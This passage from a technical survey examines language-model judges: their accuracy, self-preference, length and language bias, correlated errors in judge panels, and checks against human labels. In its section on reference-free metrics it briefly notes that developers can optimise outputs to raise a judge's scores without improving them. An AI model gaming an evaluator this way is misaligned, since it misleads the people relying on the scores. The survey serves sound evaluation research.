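r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

On MMLU-Pro, this was between 0.13 and 0.29 for all eleven judges. Being able to answer a question therefore helped the judges grade responses to it, but much less than the F1 scores suggest. The judges often misgraded responses to questions they had answered correctly themselves. On such questions, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% when grading wrong answers.

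The errors also leaned towards leniency. On MMLU-Pro, every judge accepted more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

Some of this leniency may come from how an answer is written. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested eight judges on three sets of mathematical problems and found that they tended to prefer the answer of the generally stronger model even when that answer was wrong. Simple language features, such as short sequences of parts of speech, predicted 70% of their decisions. This does not prove that the judges relied on style. A stronger model probably writes differently and is right more often, so style could also predict the verdicts of a judge that checked only the mathematics. But checking the mathematics would not explain why the judges picked the stronger model's wrong answers.

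The dependence on ability matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. An evaluator can try to correct a judge's errors statistically with a small set of true labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

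### Flawed reasoning that sounds right

Medical reasoning is harder to check than mathematics because a plausible statement may be incomplete rather than false. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a small language model recommend the next clinical step for 40 real cases in children's urology and explain its reasoning. They divided the explanations into 305 segments, each typically a sentence or two. Two physicians marked 160 segments as correct, 74 as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, a label that covered vague, hedged and partly true statements. The incorrect and uncertain segments together made up 145 flawed segments.

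Eight judges then read each case and labelled every segment correct or incorrect. The last column is the plain average of the other two. A judge that guessed at random would score 50% on it.

| Judge | Flawed segments caught | Sound segments accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 4% | 96% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10% | 98% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15% | 98% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21% | 95% | 58% |
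| Gemma 4 | 23% | 99% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28% | 93% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 82% | 63% |

The paper's introduction gives the range of catch rates as 4% to 41%, which leaves out GPT-5.4-mini.

The judges and the physicians had different instructions. The physicians had to flag incomplete or underspecified statements, but the judges' prompt defined an incorrect step as one that was inappropriate, unsupported, contradicted by the case or illogical. A judge could follow that prompt carefully and still pass many of the 71 uncertain segments.

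This can't account for the weakest judges' poor results. Qwen3-30B caught only 6 flawed segments in total, so it must have accepted at least 68 of the 74 that the physicians called incorrect. GPT-5.4-mini caught 63, but without a breakdown by type, we can't tell whether it caught most of the incorrect segments or fewer than half.

Some of these judges were much better at mathematics than at urology. GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the flawed steps in Olympiad-level solutions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed similarly in both subjects, with 46% in mathematics and 41% in urology. A good record on mathematical proofs is therefore weak evidence that a judge will catch mistakes in clinical advice.

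### Faults in the work of research agents

A research agent is a language model that searches for sources, reads them and writes a report. Its work is long, and a single error can be hard to spot. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records of such work, used a language model to insert one specific fault into each, and had people check the result. This produced 472 pairs: 140 with a fault in the reasoning, 132 in the use of tools and 200 in the final report.

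Fourteen judges scored the original and the damaged version separately, and a judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The highest success rates were 45.7% for reasoning, by GPT-OSS-120B, and 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports, both by GPT-5.3-Codex.

Because a tie counts as a failure, a success rate below 50% doesn't mean the judges did worse than chance. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs. A judge that gave random, unequal scores would have succeeded on about half, so Qwen must have given the two versions the same score almost every time. Some of the faults change only one letter. One changes "admits" to "admit" in a report, which would hardly justify a lower score on a five-point scale. Another makes a claim false by changing "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound.

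The judges did worst at comparing a claim with its source. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 faults in which an agent chose the wrong tool, but only 20 of the 54 in which a claim had no support in the retrieved material. Claude Opus 4.7 caught the most of these unsupported claims, 28 of 54.

### How a self-made reference passes on its errors

When there are no human-written references, the evaluator can ask the judge to answer each question in a separate call and use that answer as the reference. This takes one extra call per question, however many answers need grading. Lin and colleagues tested the method on their eleven judges. On MMLU-Pro, it improved grading for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly, but not for weaker ones. They warn that the threshold will differ between datasets.

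The correlation between a judge's own success and the accuracy of its verdicts also rose, to between 0.41 and 0.59 on MMLU-Pro. This is a mixed result, because it means the verdicts depend more on the judge's own answer, including when that answer is wrong.

In the jacket example, a judge whose own answer is $96 would grade as follows:

| Answer under evaluation | Matches the judge's $96? | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
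|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | No | Incorrect | No |
| $96 | Yes | Correct | No |
| $64 | No | Incorrect | Yes, by luck |

Suppose the judge answers a share g of the questions correctly, a share a of the graded answers is correct, and a wrong answer matches the judge's wrong answer with probability m. If the judge's success is independent of the graded model's, the share of right verdicts is

g + (1 − g)(1 − a)(1 − m)

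With a = 0.6 and m = 0.3, this gives:

| Judge's own accuracy (g) | Right verdicts | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 70% | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| 30% | 50% | 42% | 8% |

The last two columns are shares of all graded answers. In this example, accepting every answer would be right 60% of the time, and judging with the self-made reference is less accurate than that when g is below about 44%. A wrong reference mostly makes judges reject correct answers, whereas judges without a reference tend to accept wrong ones.

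In practice, the judge and the model under evaluation are likely to fail on the same questions. The judge then wrongly rejects fewer correct answers, but if both models also make the same mistakes, m rises and it accepts more wrong ones. This is a reason to use a judge from a different developer, although different models can still share a misconception.

An evaluator can estimate g from a sample of questions with known answers before relying on the method. The method suits only questions with a definite answer. A short story written by the judge, for example, is not a standard for grading other stories.

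### Human references

A human-written reference does not inherit the judge's mistakes. *No Free Labels*, a 2025 project, tested the value of such references on 1,200 model responses that people had labelled for correctness. Some responses were to questions from BFF-Bench, a new finance question set that includes a request to compare three methods of reporting one company's ownership interest in another. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the research, judges did poorly at grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves, and good human-written references greatly improved their agreement with the human labels. The references also reduced self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs.

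The benefit seems largest when a question has a definite answer, which fits the contrast Chen and colleagues found between reasoning problems and research reports. Only an expert can write the reference answer for a difficult question.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Another remedy is to divide a long answer into parts and check each one. *Time to REFLECT* compared judging a whole record with judging it one step at a time, and a whole report with one passage at a time. These are the success rates with a rubric:

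| Judge | Reasoning, whole record | Reasoning, by step | Report, whole | Report, by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |

Every judge did better on the smaller parts than on the whole record. The gain may be smaller in ordinary use, because the two versions in this test differ in only one place. When a judge scores a single real report, it may also flag sound passages as faulty, and the test doesn't count these errors. Judging the whole record was better for some faults that depend on context, such as drifting off topic or overlooking gaps in the evidence.

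Kohli and colleagues went further and took the final verdict away from the judge. Their method works in three steps:

1. A language model looks at one or two earlier segments and a later one, and decides whether the earlier ones establish it, merely suggest it, contradict it or give it no support. The facts of the case count as the first segment.
2. A search program works backwards from each segment. It looks for a set of supporting segments in which every member has support of its own, all the way back to the facts of the case.
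3. Segments with a complete chain of support pass. The rest fail.

When the four open-weight models from the urology test supplied the labels in step 1, this method caught 51% to 64% of the flawed segments, compared with 4% to 23% when the same models judged directly. But it accepted only 52% to 59% of the sound segments. The average of the two rates rose only from 55.6% to 56.8% across the four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 65% as an ordinary judge.

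Kohli and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean of the two rates, which penalises a judge for doing well on one and badly on the other. The best version of their method scored 0.577 on this measure, and Claude scored 0.560. Six of the eight direct judges scored below the 0.50 expected from a coin toss. The method is therefore useful mainly to someone who would rather review many sound segments than miss flawed ones, and a stricter prompt might have a similar effect.

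The method also checks only whether an explanation supports its own claims, not whether they are true. In one case, the patient needed a yearly ultrasound, and the method rightly failed a recommendation against further imaging. But it also failed a statement that an emergency was unlikely, which the physicians had marked as correct. If an explanation starts from a false premise and the reasoning that follows is sound, every later segment can pass.

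Splitting a solution into claims can miss an error in an unstated assumption. In the jacket solution, "20% of 80 is 16" and "80 + 16 = 96" are both true, but the solution wrongly assumes that adding 20% reverses a 20% discount. The judge has to identify this assumption before it can check it.

### Evidence and tools

A judge that lacks the knowledge to check a claim can look it up if the evaluator supplies sources or a search tool. A calculator or a program that runs code can likewise replace the judge's own arithmetic. The judge then doesn't need to know the answer, but it has to use the sources and tools correctly, and it can fail at that too. For example, if it enters 80 × 1.2 into the calculator when the problem calls for a different calculation, it will get the wrong answer even though the arithmetic is correct.

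In the research-agent test, the records include what the agents' tools returned, yet the best judge caught only about half of the claims that the retrieved material did not support. The urology judges also had the full case. Putting the evidence in a long prompt is evidently not enough. Showing the judge one claim together with the passage that should support it may help.

### When judges override the reference

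Even a good reference answer may not solve the whole problem, because many judges don't simply compare the answer with the reference, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. Thirteen judges then graded one answer that matched the reference and one that did not. The instructions defined correctness by the reference, so the judges should have accepted the matching answer even though it was false.

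In the harsher version of the test, the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name. These are some of the results on SciQ, a set of school science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, altered reference | Matching answers accepted, altered reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% |
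| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% |

Given an altered reference, GPT-4o correctly rejected 85.5% of the true answers, which no longer matched it, but wrongly rejected 86% of the false answers that did match. It behaved as if an answer had to both match the reference and be true. With a correct reference, the same answers meet both requirements, so the problem doesn't show.

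The problem was much smaller for some models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets, and the thinking version of Qwen lost far less than the ordinary one. Size alone did not help, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

Prompting helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, the judge relied on its own knowledge over the reference. In one, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was the actor Bing Russell. The judge correctly identified the enemy as Shere Khan and rejected the answer that matched the reference.

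Few real datasets contain a reference as absurd as that one. When the replacement was wrong but plausible, GPT-4o lost 8.4 to 22.0 points, depending on the dataset. If a real reference is wrong by accident, an evaluator may want the judge to override it. Overriding does the most harm when the reference is right and the judge is confidently wrong, for instance because a fact has changed since its training.

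Another part of the study comes closer to that situation. When a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, Lee and colleagues used the judge's answer as the altered reference. Judges were then almost equally accurate with either reference. They seem to have followed the original reference, which contradicted their answer, about as well as the altered one, which matched it, perhaps because their confidence was low on these questions. Some of the disagreements were also slight, such as "secularism" for "separationism". Judges were less likely to override references about fast-changing facts than about long-settled ones.

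The same result suggests a risk in having a judge write its own reference answers. The judge may reject a wrong reference from another source, but it has no basis for rejecting one that contains its own mistake.

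## What judges reward besides quality

Swapping the order of two answers reveals whether a judge prefers one position, but not whether it prefers an answer for its author, length or language, since these stay the same in either order. A judge may reward any of these traits, and each may also correlate with quality. For example, a model that prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence of the answers' quality before they can call such a preference a bias.

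### Human summaries against GPT-3.5

In 2023, Liu and colleagues raised the concern that language-model judges may favor text written by language models. They had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, which annotators had already compared. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores even when annotators had preferred the human ones, though the differences were small, less than a quarter of a point.

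The human preferences are weak evidence. Agreement among the annotators was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so their votes hardly separate the pairs by quality. Many summaries in the "human better" group may have been no better than GPT-3.5's. Liu and colleagues offer the difficulty of ranking the summaries as one explanation. The other is that a model may use the same criteria when it writes a summary and when it grades one. They warn that a model trained on such scores could fit its own criteria instead of the real ones.

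### Recognition or familiarity

GPT-4 favoured a related model there, not itself, but self-preference can extend to outputs that resemble the judge's own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) weigh two explanations for self-preference from 2024 in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri instead attributed the preference to familiarity, arguing that judges favour text with low perplexity.

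Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely tokens each time. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a taste for familiar text would look like self-preference. But it should also extend to similar models and to predictable human prose, whereas recognition should favour only the judge's own work.

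### Comparing one wrong answer with another

To account for answer quality when measuring a judge's bias toward its own answers, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts trusted "gold" judgments from the scores the judge gives those answers. Rewriting all the answers in one style reduced the bias, which also appeared in reasoning models. Rewriting removes cues that help a judge recognize its own answers, but it may also change how familiar the text is to the judge, so either recognition or familiarity could explain the result.

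Subtracting gold judgments leaves another problem. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and it may then pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed the most convincing test so far to deal with this:

1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a competitor's.
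2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway.
3. Replace that answer with another model's answer that also loses to the same competitor, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 pairs. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Vote for its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
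|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | General instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. This figure matches the average calculated from the relative reductions in the 50 tests outside news summarisation, but results varied widely. Some reductions exceeded 100% because the judge favoured its own losing answer less than the other model's. Capping these at 100% raises the figure to about 15%. Larger models tended to retain more of the effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

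The control is imperfect because two losing answers may not be equally bad, and on open-ended tasks other language models decided which answer had lost. Some samples are also small, such as the 20 questions behind the Qwen result in mathematics. The judges are mostly models from 2024 or earlier. The test also can't separate the effect of a judge recognizing its own answer from the effect of familiarity, since its own answer is probably also the more familiar one.

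### What a label does

Chae and colleagues tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material with no style of its own. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a model with separate terms for how strict each judge was, how good each selector was, and whether the judge was scoring its own work. The term for scoring its own work was 0.18 points with all ten judges, but fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost every selection the same one or two scores. A second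 analysis kept all ten and found no significant average effect, but large differences between judges. The average may therefore combine some judges that favour their own selections with others that do the opposite.

The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labeled each one either "your own selection" or "another language model". The label alone changed the average score by 0.43 points, and all ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label, whether or not it was true. In a smaller test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

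Chae and colleagues take the blind result as evidence against familiarity, because each model had recognisable selection habits but showed no average preference for them. The evidence is weaker for ordinary text, because every selection used the same ready-made sentences, which removed most of the differences in wording that normally affect perplexity. Given the label result, evaluators should remove any hint of authorship from the prompt, including in systems where a model revises and grades its own drafts.

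### A metric is a model of good output

Self-preference may follow from how reference-free evaluation works. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a metric with no reference is itself a model of good output:

1. A text generator amounts to a function θ(x, y), which scores output y for input x, and a search for the output with the highest score.
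2. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also needs only the input and the output. The same kind of search can look for the output with the highest M, which turns the metric into a generator.
3. That output gets the best possible score by definition, so the metric in effect uses it as a reference.
4. Systems that resemble it score well. A system that writes something better loses points for being different.

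One study tested three automatic metrics that predate prompted judges. Among them, Prism-src scores a translation by its log-probability under a translation model. A German sentence in the study uses the word *Kater*, which means both "tomcat" and "hangover". Prism-src gave a mistranslation about a powerful cat a better score (−0.4) than the correct translation (−1.6).

For each metric, Deutsch and colleagues also searched for the outputs it scored highest, then used them as references for an ordinary reference-based metric. The resulting scores for whole systems correlated with the original metric's scores at an average of 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE, both translation metrics, and 0.88 for QuestEval, a summarisation metric. These correlations do not prove that the metrics favour systems similar to their own models, because a good system would do well on both measures even without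 such favouritism. They also cite an earlier study that found no sign of it in Prism-src's rankings. Their more direct evidence is that Prism-src and QuestEval often scored human references below the output of ordinary systems.

The argument applies only partly to a prompted judge. A pointwise judge without a reference is also given only the task and the output, so some output must get its highest expected score. A pairwise judge may have no best output, because its preferences can form a cycle.

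The next premise is that a judge most prefers the output its own model would write. This is true of Prism-src by construction, because it uses the same probability for writing and scoring. A prompted judge gives its verdict in a separate step and can rate another model's answer above its own. Grok 4.3 did so in the blind test by Chae and colleagues, scoring its own selections 0.67 points below the others. Whether a prompted judge favours similar systems therefore has to be measured.

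Shared training data is a better reason to expect some resemblance. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that metrics and generators trained on the same data learn the same signs of quality, and a prompted judge may well share much of its training data with the model it grades. But COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings, was less biased against human text than the other two metrics. Developers commonly train chat models on human preferences, so prompted judges may also be less biased.

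The last step of the argument, that a judge penalises work better than its own, holds only where judging is as hard as writing. It is more of a worry for essays or advice, where the judge may be unable to recognise an improvement it wouldn't have made, than for answers the judge can test.

A developer can optimise outputs to raise a judge's scores without making the outputs better. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose how models behave, not to measure progress. They accept that a reference has no obvious use in evaluating some qualities, such as fluency.

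### Length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. According to Norman and colleagues, studies from 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to such effects. In their own results from spring 2026, they found a much smaller effect. For each of 21 judges, they calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers, using 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103. A correlation of 0.01 accounts for 0.01% of the variance, while accounting for 20% would require a correlation of about 0.45.

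A correlation near zero is what an unbiased judge would produce only if length and quality were unrelated. Let V be the verdict, D the difference in length and Q the difference in quality. If a judge responds to quality alone, and the relationships are roughly linear, then

r(V,D) = r(V,Q) × r(Q,D)

Suppose better answers tend to be longer, with r(Q,D) = 0.3, and the judge follows quality with r(V,Q) = 0.7. An unbiased judge would then show a correlation of 0.21 with length. A judge that showed only 0.01 would be marking long answers down, and its partial correlation with length, holding quality fixed, would be

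(0.01 − 0.21) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.3²)) = −0.29

If better answers were shorter, a judge could favor longer answers and the raw correlation could still be 0.01. Detecting length bias from that correlation therefore requires a separate measure of quality.

The values are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so all 21 values lie within about half a standard error of zero. If the judges were independent, more than half of the values should have been further from zero by chance. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so the coincidence is less striking. But where people had picked a winner, the judges picked the same one in 79% to 85% of pairs, so the judges' correlation with length should be close to that of people. Either length had almost nothing to do with which answers people preferred, or something in the calculation cancels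 the effect.

One possible cause, though this is only a guess, is that the code recorded verdicts by answer but length differences by position. Each length difference would then change sign after the swap while a consistent verdict stayed the same, so the two orders would cancel out in the correlation. Calculating the same correlation for the human votes would help test this. If it were clearly positive while the judges' correlation was zero, that would point to an error or to a bias against length.

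Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their single pairwise prompt. A more direct test for length bias is to pad answers with repetition and have the judge compare each padded version with its original, in both orders. The repetition adds no information, so a judge that consistently preferred the padded versions would be favouring length.

### Language

Translation is a cleaner way to hold quality fixed. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, were prompted to choose between the correct option and a wrong one without considering the language of the answers. Every judge judged each pair in both orders, except GPT-5.1 in the mixed-language test.

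When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest for European languages, lower for Asian ones and lowest for Swahili and Yoruba. These differences reflect how well the judges work in each language, not a preference between languages. To measure preference, the researchers paired an answer in English with one in a second language. They took the judge's accuracy when the English answer was correct and subtracted its accuracy when the second-language answer was correct. If a judge is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, the difference is 20 points. If each answer is correct equally often, that judge chooses the English answer 60% of the time.

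Most judges preferred the English answer when the question was in English, regardless of which answer was correct. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always leaned towards the English answer, while M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for multilingual work, almost always leaned towards the answer in the other language. In the mixed-language test, the language of the answers had more influence than the language of the question.

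Judges may prefer English answers because those answers have lower perplexity. To test this, Zhou and colleagues collected each model's natural way of answering a question, used GPT-4.1 to put both options into that style, and calculated perplexity over the words that carried the answer. The difference in log perplexity correlated with the judge's preference at about −0.3 to −0.4. Judges therefore tended to favour the answer with lower perplexity, but this accounted for only 9% to 16% of the variance in their preferences. Adding language to the statistical model improved its predictions, most of all for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

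Familiarity therefore seems to explain part of the preference. It may explain more than it appears to, because the rewriting adds noise to the perplexities, which weakens correlations. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, because models often split words in low-resource languages into more tokens, some of which are easy to predict from the previous ones.

### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

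Combining several judges does not reliably average these biases away, because judges often make the same mistakes. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared grades from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with those of native speakers on answers to riddles from around the world. The two models shared about two thirds of their errors. If each were wrong on 10% of answers and their errors were independent, the second judge would repeat only a tenth of the first judge's errors.

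Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Each also rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. So the judges' errors were not independent, even with a reference answer in the prompt.

The size of the loss depends on the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors. If n judges have errors with the same variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

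n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges that classified how one sentence relates to another. By the formula, the nine judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would count as 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for e-commerce data, applied the same formula to other panels.

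| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, judge configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, stronger and weaker models mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

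Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, while its best member alone scored 71.8%. A simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors was right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and a third of the items were drawn from those on which people disagreed most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose.

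The strongest judges shared the most errors. The three from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were 91% to 93% accurate on pairs from RewardBench 2, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Faulty labels could cause part of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent mistakes on another 4% of pairs, measured accuracy would be about 92% and the error correlation about 0.46, even if the judges shared no weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that label noise hardly changed their estimate for the ten open-weight judges, but those judges make so many other errors that a few bad labels matter much less.

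A panel's effective number measures how much independent information it has but doesn't predict its accuracy. The mixed panel in the table had the most independent information, yet its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges. Weak judges may add independent votes that are often wrong. A panel can still be worth the cost, since the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members with an effective number of only 2.6 judges.

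Evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different developers reduces the overlap. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so a new family added more than a new prompt. But among the strongest judges tested by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation was about the same across developers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40).

Counting every vote as separate evidence can also create false confidence when comparing two systems, so each pair should count as one observation, as with swapped verdicts. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side. The preference was significant in 79% of the samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

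## Checking a judge against human labels and reporting the result

Human labels are needed to establish that a judge's verdicts are correct, because swap tests, repeated runs and panels of judges can't show this. A few hundred labels are usually enough to decide whether a judge is usable, as long as they cover the right items.

### Drawing the labelled sample

The labelled items should be a random sample of the answers or pairs that the judge will grade, with enough from every system being compared. An evaluator who picks clear-cut cases will overestimate the judge's accuracy, because judges do best on those. The sample should exclude items used to tune the judge's prompt, since the prompt already fits them.

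Labellers need the same rubric as the judge, but they shouldn't see its verdicts or the names of the systems. Each labeller should see half of the pairs in reversed order, because people can have order preferences too.

If the judge agrees with the labels on 80% of items, the 95% interval is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 items and 4.5 points with 300.

### How closely people agree

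In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on MT-Bench 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 judged better than the experts did, because an expert's mistake lowers both figures, and two experts make more mistakes between them than one.

Suppose each pair has a right verdict and each expert independently finds it with probability a. Two experts then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 81% gives an a of about 0.89, so even a perfect judge would match a single expert on only about 89% of pairs. GPT-4's 85% agreement would mean that it was right on about 94%. These figures are rough because real pairs differ in difficulty and a judge may share the experts' mistakes, but 100% agreement with one expert is still the wrong target.

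Taking the majority label from three people raises the ceiling, because with the same a, the majority would be right on about 97% of pairs. However many labellers there are, readers need to know how well they agreed with one another on the same items, with ties counted the same way.

### When several verdicts are defensible

Some disagreement arises without a mistake, because vague instructions or missing context can lead a single person to consider more than one answer correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and argue that it undermines the usual practice of asking each labeller for exactly one answer.

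Suppose people label 40 of 100 comments toxic and 60 not toxic, but would also accept "toxic" as a reasonable label for 20 of those 60. A platform that wants to remove every comment that could reasonably count as toxic has to remove these 20 as well as the 40 labeled toxic. A judge that flags exactly those 60 comments agrees with the human labels only 80% of the time, while one that matches every label misses 20 comments the platform wants to remove.

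Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when they compared single answers. When they took all acceptable answers into account, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. The existing datasets contained only single answers, so the researchers had to reconstruct which others people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions. The 30% gap is therefore plausible but has not been measured directly.

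The underlying problem is one of missing information. Zhang and colleagues proved that forced choices can't reveal how often a rater would have called a tie, and this applies to people as much as to models. The best remedy depends on which labels the evaluator has:

- **No labels yet.** Add a "tie" or "maybe" option and tell labellers exactly when to use it.
- **No workable definition of a tie.** Ask labellers to mark every answer they would accept, and compare the shares. If 50% of people accept "yes" for an item and 80% accept "no", while the judge accepts them on 40% and 90% of repeated runs, the squared error for that item is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The judge with the lowest average error is the best match.
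- **Single answers for the whole set.** Label about 100 items both ways and use them to estimate what the other labels left out. In the experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, this worked almost as well as having complete data.

Marking every acceptable answer may take labellers more effort, and the method doesn't cover continuous scales.

### Raw agreement and kappa on the same judges

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with the labels of three test sets. The table shows seven of them, with each judge's rank by kappa in brackets. For raw agreement, the researchers left out the pairs that people had called ties.

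| Judge | MT-Bench, raw | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, raw | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 (1) | 0.964 | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 (2) | 0.956 | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.845 | 0.486 (3) | 0.791 | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 (5) | 0.664 | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
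| GPT-oss 120B | 0.833 | 0.441 (12) | 0.854 | 0.687 (6) | 0.880 (3) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 (17) | 0.868 | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 (21) | 0.696 | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

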